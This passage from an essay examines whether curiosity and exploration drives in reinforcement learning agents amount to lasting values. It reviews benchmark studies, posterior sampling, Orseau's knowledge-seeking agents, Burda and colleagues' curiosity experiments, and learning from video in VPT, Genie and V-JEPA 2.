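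The clouds and Rule 110 pose a different problem from the noisy television, which an ideal information-seeker ignores. An agent that knew the rule and had unlimited computing power could predict Rule 110 perfectly, so it would gain no information from watching it either. A real network has limited computing power and keeps finding regularities it had missed, so objectives such as learning progress or ensemble disagreement could go on rewarding it for years while working as designed. Osband and colleagues make a related point about visit-count bonuses, which work well only when they group similar states in a way that fits the task.

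Byrnes's argument is persuasive for an agent that learns from scratch through its own actions. It applies less clearly to a system that starts from a model with extensive prior training, and according to the Asterisk essay, many AI researchers believe that sufficiently large language models don't need this machinery. If his second claim is right, it makes the agent even less value-free. Information gain ranks a cloud and a conversation only by how much the agent can still learn from each. A drive to attend to speech favours a particular subject, which an engineer has to choose.

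### Twenty-four objectives against random action

Keller and colleagues tested whether exploration drives do better than random action in practice, using 24 objectives. Nine are curiosity objectives, which reward prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress. Four are entropy objectives, which reward visits to rarely seen states. The other 11 are competency objectives, which reward control or the learning of distinguishable skills, and they include several versions of empowerment.

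Each agent used DreamerV3 or one of two variants that learn their latent states differently. While it explored, the task reward trained a separate reward predictor and task policy but couldn't influence the world model or the exploration. Keller and colleagues then measured how well the task policy performed before the agent had any practice directed at the task. They compared the results with those of an agent trained on the task reward throughout and an agent that explored at random. In Craftax, the random agent chose each available action with equal probability. In the body-control tasks, it drew each motor command from a bell curve, added more noise and kept the result within the permitted range.

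In the first test, agents explored 25 simulated body-control tasks for one million steps, using measurements such as joint positions as input. Many objectives matched the agent trained on the task. In Craftax, agents explored for five million steps using images as input, and the best combination of objective and model reached 51% of the task-trained agent's score. Many of the entropy and competency objectives lost their advantage over random action there.

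Curiosity objectives did best overall in both tests. This fits step 3 if "aiming at information" means reducing uncertainty about how the world works, since entropy objectives reward variety and competency objectives reward control. But the competency objectives may instead have failed because they rely on estimates of how much information an action or skill carries about its results, which Keller and colleagues suspect become unreliable with images. Plain prediction error was among the best objectives in Craftax, which is surprising given the noisy television problem.

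More elaborate objectives were not consistently better. Keller and colleagues also compared agents that kept their world models and stored data before practising a task with agents that started from scratch. They measured how much better the first group did, as a percentage of the task-trained score, and averaged the results over nine settings.

Simple ensemble disagreement gained 19.8%, while conditional information gain, which uses an ensemble in a more complex way, gained 10.7%. Random network distillation gained 20.1%, and Never Give Up, which multiplies that signal by a measure of novelty within the current episode, gained 23.8%.

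Never Give Up also produced the largest gain in Craftax. After 500,000 steps of practice on the task, its agent scored 15.8. An agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 after the same practice and needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8. These figures leave out the five million steps of exploration that came before practice. With those included, exploring first took more steps in total for a single task. If every task saved as much practice, exploring first would reduce the total once there were two tasks. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the exploration drive, because the agent that started from scratch had no earlier experience. Part of the gain could come from having spent five million steps in the game, which an agent acting at random would also have had.

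Even with the better objectives, agents still failed at some tasks. Keller and colleagues gave a simulated robot arm one million steps in a kitchen. An agent using random network distillation learned to open the microwave every time, but no objective led to an agent that could open the hinged cabinet. Only one objective led to success with the bottom burner, in 20% of trials.

Khanzada and Kwon trained a simulated car to seek ensemble disagreement for 500,000 steps in one town, then froze the exploration policy and ran it on set routes in a new town. It completed 73.2% of the runs without a failure, compared with 55.8% for random network distillation and 48.6% for a prediction-error objective. After 10,000 further steps of training to avoid collisions, it completed 94.8% in the new town, compared with 88.4% for an agent that had trained on that task for 510,000 steps. These are good results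 for disagreement, but the comparison didn't include a random agent, so they don't show that the car needed an exploration drive.

The rules for ending an episode may also have contributed. During exploration, an episode ended if the car crashed, left the road, crossed a lane marking or stood still for too long, so a car that drove properly could collect intrinsic reward for longer. Disagreement alone doesn't measure whether the car stays in its lane, so some of the car's good driving probably came from these rules, which Khanzada and Kwon chose.

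### Gwern's case against curiosity

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* that animals need curiosity because of limits that machines don't share. A kitten has to play at hunting because it can't receive a copy of an adult cat's brain, and its genes can't hold everything its mother learned. A robot cat could start with a copy of a fully trained network and adjust to its new body within seconds or minutes.

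On this view, curiosity is a skill that an agent learns only if it increases reward. Curiosity does this only if the agent's surroundings contain something new to discover but are not so unpredictable that discoveries are useless. The agent also needs a memory, a way to use what it learns and a life long enough for learning to be worth the effort. Gwern suggests five possible substitutes for curiosity: existing data, simulation, large fleets, simple randomness and posterior sampling.

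**Existing data** may already contain what the agent needs. Gwern mentions the vast stock of video of people doing things, including idiotic stunts, and suggests that humans may have explored so much that a network needn't explore for itself. The agent would then need no exploration drive, although someone's curiosity, boredom or bravado still produced the stunts. This doesn't refute step 3, because the argument already stops applying at step 2 to an agent that learns only from recordings.

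An agent can make mistakes in simulation with little consequence. In domain randomisation, engineers vary the simulated physics from one run to the next, so the agent has to learn to adapt quickly to whatever body and surroundings it is given. Such an agent may wiggle a leg to find out how it responds. Gwern points out that this can look like curiosity even though the agent places no value on information for its own sake. The agent no longer has a built-in exploration drive, but the engineers now decide which properties vary and over what range, which affects what the agent can learn to expect. They also need a simulator, and if the purpose is to learn how an unfamiliar room works, building a simulator of that room requires already knowing much of what the agent is meant to learn.

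Large fleets can replace some deliberate exploration with many random attempts. If a million robots each try the 20-stage lock once at random, there is about a 60% chance that at least one of them opens it, and every other robot can then download the solution. But each additional stage requires twice as many robots for the same chance, and a 40-stage lock would take about a trillion attempts. A fleet's experience also depends on its owners and customers, who choose what it explores through the tasks they request. Household robots would open many drawers because people want things put away, but would seldom find out what happens when somebody overloads one.

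**Simple randomness** is the substitute that most clearly removes the drive. Gwern says epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated reward but sometimes picks one at random, works surprisingly well. Osband and colleagues agree that agents with naive exploration have achieved impressive results in backgammon, Atari games and Go. But they suggest that naive exploration may be why those agents needed so much data, which for one Go program meant hundreds of billions to trillions of simulated games. A physical robot can't practise on that scale. Without a task reward, the agent also has no best action to favour, so epsilon-greedy exploration becomes purely random action and has all the same difficulties in the combination lock.

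### Posterior sampling

Gwern's most interesting substitute for an exploration drive is posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling. A posterior is a probability distribution over hypotheses about the world, given the evidence so far. At the start of an episode, the agent draws one hypothesis from this distribution and acts as if it were certain. It then uses the results to update the distribution. In a fleet, each robot can draw a different hypothesis and send its results back to a shared model. Gwern compares the individual robots to "zealous closed-minded fanatics", because each follows its hypothesis to success or destruction without anything resembling curiosity.

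The method works well in the 20-stage lock. Suppose the robot knows that there is a reward at the end but has no idea which buttons are correct. It starts with about a million equally likely combinations, draws one and tries it. If it fails at stage three, it has learned the first three correct buttons, and every later draw includes them. It opens the drawer on the 11th attempt on average, the same as the robot that deliberately remembered its mistakes. The robot gathers information efficiently without receiving a bonus for it, because its remaining uncertainty leads it to try different things.

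An agent that draws a new hypothesis at every step may keep changing direction and never get far enough to test any of them. Osband and colleagues therefore have the agent draw a whole value function, its estimate of future reward from every state, and follow it for an entire episode. The agent draws a value function because drawing from the exact posterior is too difficult in large environments.

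Gwern calls posterior sampling optimal for a population of agents, but Osband and colleagues say it is close to optimal for some problems and much less efficient than other methods for problems with a more complex information structure. Suppose a wall has 1,000 buttons, only one of which turns on the lamp, and a label beside the door identifies it. Reading the label takes one step and earns no reward. A robot using posterior sampling acts as if a sampled hypothesis were true, and every hypothesis specifies which button works, so the robot never reads the label and presses about 500 buttons on average. A robot that valued information, even only as a means to turning on the lamp, would read the label first.

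Reward-free learning poses a more basic problem. Under posterior sampling, a robot does whatever would earn the most reward if its hypothesis were true. Without a task reward, every action is equally good under every hypothesis, so the robot has no reason to go to the lock. Engineers could solve this by inventing rewards, as Jin and colleagues do, and rewarding each robot for reaching a different state. No robot would then be curious in the ordinary sense, but the rule that generates the rewards would still send the fleet to places because the model needs data from them. That rule is an exploration drive that belongs to the fleet rather than to any one robot.

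## Whether an exploration drive counts as a value, and whether it lasts

According to step 4 of the argument, a rule for seeking information ranks actions and their outcomes. According to step 5, this ranking affects what the agent does, during learning or afterwards. Whether either step shows that the agent has values depends on where in the agent the intrinsic reward operates and for how long.

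### Signal, objective and preference

A **training signal** is a number that a training process uses to adjust a network. When the robot's trip to the drawer receives a disagreement reward of 0.3, training makes the movements that led there more probable. The policy network may contain no estimate of disagreement, since it only has to produce movements that received high rewards in the past.

An **objective** is what an agent's choices aim at, and it becomes visible when circumstances change. Suppose two robots are trained in a room where the drawer is always to the left of the door. One learns to go to the drawer and the other learns to turn left, and both earn the same reward. If an engineer then moves the drawer to the right, only the first robot finds it. The reward signal alone therefore doesn't reveal an agent's objective. The objective is easier to identify in an agent that plans,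 because the agent scores each plan and chooses the best.

A **lasting preference** is an objective that still guides the agent after all training ends. If the robot then has no task but still heads for unopened drawers, wherever they are, it has a lasting preference for them.

Step 4 is about objectives, and the disputed half of step 5 is about lasting preferences. An intrinsic reward formula is direct evidence only of a training signal, unless the agent uses the formula to plan.

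### The knowledge-seeking agent

The purest example of exploration as an objective is theoretical. AIXI is an idealised reinforcement learner that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Orseau (2011) argued in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* that AIXI is not fully autonomous, and proposed an agent that needs no teacher because its goal is to explore its whole world. In *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) extended the idea to environments with randomness.

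Their agent receives no reward but has a utility function. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of such agents, defines a "utility agent" as a reinforcement learner with a bounded utility function in place of reward. The function takes everything the agent has done and observed, plus its next action, and returns a number. The agent has this function from the start and maximises the discounted sum of its future utility.

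For the knowledge-seeking agent, utility is information gain. Let each hypothesis ν about the world have a weight w(ν), and let ξ be the agent's overall prediction, the weighted average of what the hypotheses predict. The gain from an observation is the entropy of the weights before it minus their entropy afterwards. The expected gain from an action is

Σ w(ν) KL(ν ‖ ξ),

where KL(ν ‖ ξ) is the average number of extra bits of surprise that the agent incurs by predicting with ξ when ν is true.

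For the untouched lever, the true wiring gives the result a probability of 1 and ξ gives it 1/2, so the expected gain is again 1 bit. At the random screen, ξ assigns the same probabilities as every hypothesis, so the gain is again 0.

The gains add up to the entropy at the start minus the entropy at the end. With ten such levers, the robot starts with 10 bits of uncertainty and can gain only 10 bits in its whole life. After the tenth lever, every action has a utility of 0. The utility function hasn't changed, but it no longer favours any action. An agent that considers infinitely many environments can start with infinite entropy, so it may never run out of information to gain.

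Orseau's original 2011 agent had the noisy television problem. In a 2013 MIRI interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, he said that it might stare at a detuned television forever. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) distinguishes entropy-seeking agents, which are distracted by noise, from information-seeking agents, which try to work out which environment they are in. The 2013 version of Orseau's agent does not count noise as information, and Orseau and colleagues prove that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take.

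The 2013 agent also avoids inescapable traps. Suppose the robot knows that a trapdoor leads to a dark cell where every observation will be the same. An agent that only maximized prediction accuracy would do perfectly in the cell. The knowledge-seeking agent would learn nothing there and lose the chance to learn more about the room. It acts as if it valued its freedom, but only because freedom gives it access to information. Once it had learned everything about the room, it would have no reason to avoid the cell.

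This agent has values even though it has no reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that such agents can focus solely on exploration, with no need to balance it against exploitation. Step 5 is true of them by construction, because no different goal takes over later. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes Orseau's agents in a general class of utility functions for AIXI-like agents.

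The agent's preferences are unusual, however, because they rank histories by what the agent learns. It prefers histories in which it finds out how the lever works, regardless of whether the lamp ends up on or off. This is a preference among outcomes only if "the robot now knows" counts as an outcome. The ranking still has side effects, since the utility function gives the robot no reason to return the lever to its original position.

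*AIXIjs* presents knowledge as an objective quantity once someone has chosen the class of models and the prior (the starting weights). But if an engineer makes the robot 99% sure of the wiring from the start, the expected gain from the lever drops from 1 bit to about 0.08, even though the utility function is the same.

### Agents with only curiosity

Neural networks have no such explicit utility function, so researchers have to infer their objectives from their behavior. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. In the main experiments, the agents' only reward was their error in predicting a compressed list of features for each image.

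Many of these agents learned to stay alive. In a standard training setup, this could easily have been an artefact, because an agent stops collecting reward when it dies, so any positive reward teaches it to live longer. Even a constant reward of 1 per step leads to a high score in Breakout, a game where the player breaks bricks by bouncing a ball off a paddle. Burda and colleagues therefore removed the end-of-episode signal, which made death an ordinary transition to the opening screen.

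The agents still avoided dying, because death returned them to scenes they could already predict. Suppose familiar scenes give a reward of 0.1 per step, unfamiliar ones give 1, and an agent needs 50 steps to get back to where it died. Each death then reduces the agent's reward by about 45. In Breakout, every broken brick makes the remaining pattern more complicated, while losing the last life restores the full, predictable wall.

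The agent stays alive as a means of reaching less predictable scenes, which looks like a preference for survival itself. By the same reasoning, an agent would seek death if death led to a new level. To test this directly, one could change what follows death and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

Curiosity also produced behaviour that nobody had asked for. When curious agents controlled both paddles in two-player Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator. Curious agents scored more than random ones in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the network produced its features. Burda and colleagues suggest that this is partly because game designers reward progress with new things. In some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random ones. A match between curiosity and a human goal can therefore come from the environment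 as much as from the agent.

The simulated car that Khanzada and Kwon trained in 2025 is a more recent example. But its episodes ended when it crashed, so it could have learned to avoid crashes in the way Burda and colleagues tried to rule out.

In the noisy television test, agents explored a nine-room maze containing a television, and one of their actions changed the channel at random. Curiosity wasn't their only drive, since they also received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The television slowed learning drastically, but its attraction wasn't always permanent, because some agents came to reach the goal consistently with enough training.

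*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar trap in an ordinary game, Montezuma's Revenge, where the player searches connected rooms for keys and treasure. An agent rewarded for prediction error ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so the agent could never predict whether its next step would take it across the boundary. It finished with an average score of 400, against 8,152 for an agent using random network distillation. Both agents also received the game's own reward.

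In a separate experiment, agents explored the same game with random network distillation and no game reward. One found 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level. The agents picked up keys and opened doors, which earn points, because this led to new rooms. But they didn't keep scoring consistently, because they had no reason to repeat an action once it was familiar. They therefore had no stable preference for keys. If they had a stable objective, it was to reach whatever was still unfamiliar, and what was unfamiliar kept changing.

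### When only the data remains

An exploration drive can still influence an agent after the learning phase through the data it gathered, and in some designs this is its only lasting influence. Sekar and colleagues keep the dataset and the world model but not the exploration policy. Keller and colleagues also start their adaptation tests with a new task policy, value function and reward predictor.

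The data can still affect what the agent does later. Keller and colleagues compared task policies that had trained inside the world model for 5,000, 50,000 or 500,000 updates before practising in the real environment. For a simulated walker that learned from images, more training in the model improved performance both before and after practice. In Craftax, it made the policies worse at learning from practice. Keller and colleagues suggest that the model may predict familiar states accurately but represent the transitions needed for further progress poorly, so a policy that trains there for longer becomes more specialised to what the model already covers.

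Suppose a robot explored the drawers thoroughly but hardly touched the door. When it later has to put a cup somewhere safe, it may choose a drawer even if there is a better shelf behind the door, which would look to an observer like a preference for drawers.

But "value" is probably the wrong word for this, because the dataset doesn't rank anything and the new task policy is optimized only for the task reward. The effect is like that of a map drawn by an explorer who loved coastlines, which shows the coast in detail and leaves the interior blank. People who use the map will tend to travel along the coast, but they don't acquire the explorer's love of coastlines.

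Supplying the missing data would distinguish the two cases. A robot with a gap in its data misjudges the shelf and changes its choice once it has that data. A robot that preferred drawers would still give up some task reward to use one, even knowing that the shelf was better. A defender of the argument could reply that the exploration policy had an objective, so the process that produced the model was not value-free. This is true, but it supports only the half of step 5 that concerns the learning phase. The claim that a value lasts is false for designs that keep only the data and the model, because only a bias in coverage remains.

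### When experience becomes a preference

A designer can add a rule that turns data into a preference. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) built an agent called Pepper with such a rule in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*. They first trained a world model and froze its weights. The training data came from a random policy according to the main text, but from exploration with Plan2Explore's disagreement reward according to the appendix, so it isn't clear how much an exploration drive shaped the model.

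Pepper then acts in short episodes and counts the states it encounters. Every category of state starts with an equal count, and after each episode Pepper adds the new counts, multiplied by a learning rate. Each category's share of the total is Pepper's preference for it. Pepper scores each plan partly by how much uncertainty the plan would resolve and partly by how probable the resulting states are under these preferences.

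Suppose there are only two categories, wall and floor, each with a starting count of 1. After eight views of the wall and two of the floor, with a learning rate of 1, the counts are 9 and 3. The preferred probabilities are then 75% and 25%, and their logarithms are about −0.4 and −2 bits. Other things being equal, and ignoring Pepper's random sampling of preferences, the agent now chooses the floor only if it offers about 1.6 bits more information than the wall. Each further look at the wall widens this gap.

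The agents behaved accordingly. On a fixed map of frozen tiles, they eventually stayed within a small area. Their paths varied most when the map changed every 20 steps. When it changed at every step, they again headed directly for one of two places. In a 3D room with grey walls and coloured floor tiles, the agents came to strongly prefer looking at the walls, and those that started beside a wall stayed there. In a separate experiment, when Sajid and colleagues removed accumulated counts, the agents consistently explored.

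Pepper fits the definition of a lasting preference rather well. Its preference carries over between episodes and guides its plans, and its designers did not tell it to prefer grey walls. But they did specify that familiar things are good, which is almost the opposite of an exploration drive. Early exploration determines what the agent can become familiar with, and the counting rule turns this history into a preference. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out an external reward gives up control over the agent's behaviour, and they advise against using Pepper where such control is necessary, as in autonomous vehicles.

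### Reused policies and value estimates

A drive can also persist because engineers keep the policy it trained. When Khanzada and Kwon ran their car's frozen exploration policy in a new town, the car no longer needed to calculate disagreement, but it still drove in the ways that disagreement had rewarded. It is less clear whether the car was still seeking novelty, since it might only have learned to keep to the road.

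Burda and colleagues tested whether skills learned through curiosity transfer between levels of Super Mario Bros. They trained agents on Level 1-1 and then on another level, with curiosity as the only reward throughout. Compared with agents that started from scratch, the experienced agents did much better on Level 1-2, which has similar colours. On Level 1-3, which has a different colour scheme, only agents with learned features benefited. The skills transferred, but because the curiosity reward was still present, the experiment can't show whether a preference for novelty would have survived without it.

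An old value function can have a more direct effect. Suppose exploration left the robot with an estimate of 5 for the drawer and 0.1 for the corridor. The new task gives a reward of 1 for delivering a cup at the end of the corridor and nothing for opening the drawer. If each visit moves an estimate 10% of the way towards the task reward, and the robot always goes where the estimate is highest, it visits the drawer 38 times before it tries the corridor. After that, the old estimate has little influence. If the engineers had deployed the robot without further training, the drawer's estimate would have stayed at 5.

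Burda and colleagues' agent learns separate estimates of future game reward, V_E, and future intrinsic reward, V_I, and adds them to get the total value. They separated the estimates mainly so that the two rewards could have different time horizons and be handled differently when the agent dies. The separation also lets an engineer delete V_I without losing what the agent has learned about the game. Deleting it doesn't immediately remove the drive's influence, because the policy network was trained on the sum and its behavior stays the same until further training changes it.

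### A standing term in the reward

The drive most clearly lasts when it stays part of the reward. The agent then maximises r = e + i, where e is the task reward and i is the exploration bonus. The bonus usually shrinks as the agent becomes familiar with its surroundings, but the rule that produces it still applies.

The best-known example is an agent that Burda and colleagues describe under the heading "Dancing with skulls". It was rewarded with both the score in Montezuma's Revenge and a random network distillation bonus. Once it had obtained all the game reward it could reliably get, it often stayed near dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull, passing between laser gates, and getting on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that it may do this because dangerous states are hard to reach, so they are rare in its experience and remain relatively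 novel.

The same kind of objective can produce both this behaviour and the survival behaviour in the other study, though the two seem contradictory. Death was unrewarding because it led back to familiar scenes, while narrowly avoiding death was rewarding because it was unusual. An observer might conclude that the agent valued safety after seeing only the survival behaviour, or risk after seeing only the narrow escapes.

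The skull example also shows that a bonus can have little effect on behaviour until the task reward runs out. In a preliminary test on five Atari games with sparse rewards, Burda and colleagues gave the game reward a weight of 1 and the curiosity reward a weight of 0.01, and curiosity improved the results in four. Even with a weight this small, if two routes to the drawer are equally good for the task and one passes an unfamiliar lever with a disagreement reward of 0.3, the extra 0.003 is enough to decide the route.

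A standing drive is even harder to isolate in the brain-like agent that Byrnes describes. Such an agent has no separate exploration policy that engineers could throw away. Throughout its life, a single learning subsystem learns from the rewards for curiosity and all its other drives. Byrnes distinguishes these built-in drives from explicit goals, which develop as the drives interact with what the agent has learned. If he is right, an interest in machines that began as curiosity could become part of the same value estimates that guide everything else the agent does. Removing the curiosity reward would stop reinforcing that interest but would not immediately erase it.

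### Switching the drive off

Byrnes's claim that engineers could later switch the curiosity drive off depends on instrumental information-seeking replacing it. Suppose a robot has to fetch a cup from one of two cupboards with glass doors. Looking through the glass takes one step, and opening the wrong cupboard wastes ten. If each cupboard is equally likely to hold the cup, opening one without looking wastes five steps on average, so the robot should look first even if it has no curiosity drive. If it is already 95% sure where the cup is, looking would take one step to save an average of half a step, so it should open the cupboard at once.

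Instrumental information-seeking can therefore replace the drive where information is useful for the task. It prompts a narrower range of exploration than the drive does, because the robot stops looking when the answer is unlikely to change what it does. This is an advantage for Byrnes's purpose, but a drawback for an engineer who wants the world model to keep improving for tasks that nobody has thought of yet.

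The claim also depends on how the agent learned. While a curiosity reward is active, the agent is rewarded just for looking, so it can explore very well without having learned that information helps with anything else. In a purely reward-free phase, it has no other goal for information to serve. To learn that information is useful for a task, the agent must either receive task rewards while the drive is still on or work out from its world model that looking first leads to better results. In an agent with separate value estimates, an engineer could check this before switching the drive off. If V_E is higher for looking than for opening a cupboard at once, the agent has learned that looking helps with the task.

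The nine-room maze shows why an agent needs a drive and why the drive is difficult to remove. Without the television, agents that received only the reward at the goal never found it, while those that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. Switching off curiosity then would probably do little harm, because the agent already knows the route. But if someone moved the goal, the old route would be useless and the agent would have to know how to search. Practice with a single fixed goal does little to teach that.

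A drive that rewards nearby novelty may also fail to teach the long-term planning that is supposed to replace it. The first level of the game Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. The final room is behind two doors, so the agent must save two keys by leaving two easier doors closed, although opening them would earn an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues found that their exploration bonus gave the agent too little incentive to save its keys, and it rarely discovered this strategy.

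Keller and colleagues point out that animals remain intrinsically motivated throughout their lives. This is only weak evidence against Byrnes's view, since evolution may have had no good way to switch curiosity off, and an animal's surroundings keep changing. But it suggests that when to remove the drive depends on whether the agent will face anything new. In a stable room, an agent that seeks only to resolve its uncertainty may not need its drive switched off, because its exploration subsides by itself. In experiments by Sajid and colleagues, an agent without learned preferences explored more when the map began to change.

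Engineers could test Byrnes's claim by switching off the drive and then putting a closed box in the room. The robot must know that the contents don't affect any of its tasks and that opening the box takes a few extra steps. A robot that seeks information only as a means to other goals would leave the box closed. If it opens the box, this could be a habit left over from training, so engineers would need to vary the box's appearance, its position and the way it opens. A robot that still took the extra steps to find out what was inside would have a lasting preference for information.

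## Learning from video and logged data, and whose aims shaped the data

A passive learner needs no exploration drive. It may learn from internet video, which shows what happened but not the key presses or muscle movements that caused it, or from logged data, such as robot recordings that include the commands. The aims of the people who produced the data still affect what it can learn. In a video of a drawer being opened, for example, somebody chose to open the drawer, film it and keep the recording.

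The data depends on which actions the people in the recordings chose and which recordings researchers selected. A log may record the actions, or the system may have to infer them. Some systems later receive a reward or gather their own experience.

### Video PreTraining

In the game Minecraft, players gather materials and build things from them. The internet holds an enormous amount of video of people playing it, but the videos don't record which keys the players pressed. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, filled in the missing actions and then trained a network to imitate the players:

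1. Train a labeller. Paid players recorded 1,962 hours of play together with their key presses and mouse movements. A network called an inverse dynamics model learned to work out each action from the frames before and after it.
2. Label the videos. The labeller added its best guess at the actions to about 70,000 hours of Minecraft video from the internet.
3. Imitate. A second network learned to predict each player's next action from the frames so far, which researchers call behavioural cloning.

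The labeller estimates p(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T) using every frame in a clip, whereas the imitator's policy π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ) can use only the frames up to the present. This makes labelling much easier than imitation. If a drawer is closed in one frame and open in the next, the labeller can infer that someone probably pulled it, without inferring why. The imitator must predict from the closed drawer whether the person will want something inside. On held-out recordings, the labeller predicted 90.6% of key presses correctly. It needed roughly a hundredth as much data as imitation did, and Baker and colleagues suggest that 100 hours of paid play might have been enough.

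In an earlier method, the imitator itself played the game to gather the labeller's training data. If the imitator never tried to smelt iron, the labeller would never learn to recognise smelting. Baker and colleagues instead paid people to play, because people reach most of the relevant parts of the game. The players did the exploring that the learner would otherwise have had to do.

The researchers first told the paid players only to play as they normally would, and later gave some of them specific tasks, such as collecting as much wood as possible. They found the internet videos by searching for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and rejected those whose descriptions contained words such as "multiplayer" or "timelapse", which left about 270,000 hours. Crowd workers then sorted 8,800 frames by whether they showed ordinary survival play without logos or a picture of the player.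 A classifier trained on their answers cut the collection to 70,000 hours. Many of the search phrases were for beginners' guides, so the imitator probably learned from a lot of play that was meant to teach.

The resulting policy chopped down trees, swam, hunted animals and took items from chests in villages. Chopping one log takes about 60 attack commands in a row, which an agent choosing at random whether to attack would manage about once in a billion billion attempts. But the policy made an average of only 0.19 crafting tables in an hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the paid players.

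When Baker and colleagues trained the policy further on about 3,000 hours of video from the start of people's games, it made 2.5 times as many crafting tables as before. When they instead used about 420 hours of recordings of paid players who had to build a basic house in ten minutes, it made 213 times as many as before and began to make stone tools. This is good evidence that a policy takes on the habits that go with its demonstrators' aims, but it doesn't isolate the effect of those aims, because the house-building recordings also had true action labels instead of guessed ones.

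In the last stage, Baker and colleagues let the policy play about 1.3 million ten-minute games and rewarded it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. That is roughly 217,000 hours, or three times the length of the video it had imitated. A policy that started from random weights earned almost no reward. One that began by imitating all the videos learned to make furnaces but not to use them. One that had also trained on the start-of-game videos made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games.

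The policy was rewarded for items and not for novelty, so it had human habits rather than an exploration bonus to lead it to iron or diamonds. Baker and colleagues call these habits an exploration prior, meaning a starting tendency that makes useful discoveries more likely. They also penalised the policy for drifting too far from the imitator. Without this penalty, progress stopped at simple wooden items, probably because the policy forgot later skills before it could use them. The result supports Gwern's suggestion that human data can replace built-in curiosity, although the agent still needed a lot of its own experience.

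### Genie and latent actions

Video PreTraining needs some recordings with known actions. Genie, a model from Google DeepMind that turns a single image into a playable game, learns without any. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Genie*, trained it on videos of two-dimensional platform games, in which a character runs and jumps between ledges. It relies on latent actions, which are codes that the model invents to account for the change from one frame to the next:

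1. Infer the codes. An encoder receives the frames so far and the next frame, and chooses one of eight codes. A decoder receives the frames so far and the code, and tries to reconstruct the next frame. The code is the decoder's only information about what happened next, so training pushes it to represent the most important change.
2. Train the predictor. A larger network learns to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and the code.
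3. Let someone play. The user supplies an image and chooses a code at each step, and the predictor generates the frames that follow. The encoder is no longer necessary.

The codes came to stand for actions such as left, right, jump and do nothing, and each kept its meaning from one image to another. Users have to try each code to learn what it does. *VideoWorld* (2025) describes two related methods, LAPO and LAPA. LAPO also infers actions from video by checking whether they help to predict what follows. LAPA uses latent actions to train models for robots.

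The method doesn't ensure that a code represents something the player did. Suppose an engineer trains such a model on video of the eight-picture screen in the robot's room. A choice among eight codes carries up to 3 bits, just enough to identify the next picture. Training could produce codes that mean "show the boat" or "show the tree", and a user could then choose the picture even though nobody in the room could. This would be a passive version of the noisy television problem. Platform games suit the method because the player's character causes much of the change that earlier frames don't predict.

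To collect the videos, Bruce and colleagues searched for titles that contained both words related to platform games and an action word such as "speedrun" or "playthrough". This gave 55 million clips, or about 244,000 hours. They rated 10,000 videos by hand on whether they showed clear play without menus or streamers' faces, then trained a classifier on the best and worst. Filtering with it left about 30,000 hours. A test model trained on this smaller collection generated more realistic video than one trained on everything, scoring 54.8 against 61.4 on a measure where lower is better.

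The search words may also affect which parts of a game the model learns about. A speedrunner tries to finish as fast as possible and has reason to skip side rooms, whereas someone recording a full playthrough has reason to visit them. Bruce and colleagues didn't measure this effect.

A small case study showed that a simple predictor can learn without purposeful players. An agent acted at random for 1,000 steps in each of about 10,000 levels of CoinRun, a simple platform game. A model trained on those 10 million steps also learned consistent, playable actions. For simple surroundings, this counts against step 3 of the argument. But the game's level generator kept placing the agent in new scenes, so the agent didn't have to find variety for itself, as a robot acting at random in one room would.

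Genie predicts frames and does not choose actions. To obtain a policy, Bruce and colleagues used its encoder to assign action codes to video of an expert playing CoinRun, then trained a separate network to predict those codes. With only 200 expert samples to match the codes to real buttons, this policy scored as well as one trained on the true actions. The expert was a reinforcement learning agent, so the policy copied behaviour shaped by a reward that it never received.

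### V-JEPA 2

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, aimed to control a real robot arm with a model that had learned mostly by watching. The model, built at Meta, predicts embeddings instead of pixels, so it can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. It learns in two stages, after which a planner uses it:

1. Fill in missing video. Training hides parts of a video, and the model predicts their embeddings from the parts that remain.
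2. Learn what robot actions do. The researchers freeze the encoder, which turns images into embeddings. They then train a new predictor to estimate the next embedding from the earlier ones, the arm's position and its movement.
3. Plan towards a picture. A person supplies an image of the desired result. The planner tries out many action sequences in the model and looks for one that leads close to the goal. The robot takes the first action, looks again and plans again.

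In the first stage, training minimises

‖P(E(x), Δ) − Ē(y)‖₁,

where x is the video with parts hidden, y is the full video, E is the encoder, P is the predictor and Δ marks the hidden positions. The loss counts only those positions. Ē is a slowly updated copy of the encoder that receives no training signal directly. If the encoder could freely adjust both sides, it might give every image the same embedding, which would be perfectly predictable and useless.

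The planner minimises a similar distance, ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁, where s is the arm's current position, and z and z_g are the embeddings of the current image and the goal image. This formula contains no reward for novelty or information. If the goal image shows a cup in the drawer, the planner selects movements that are predicted to put the cup there.

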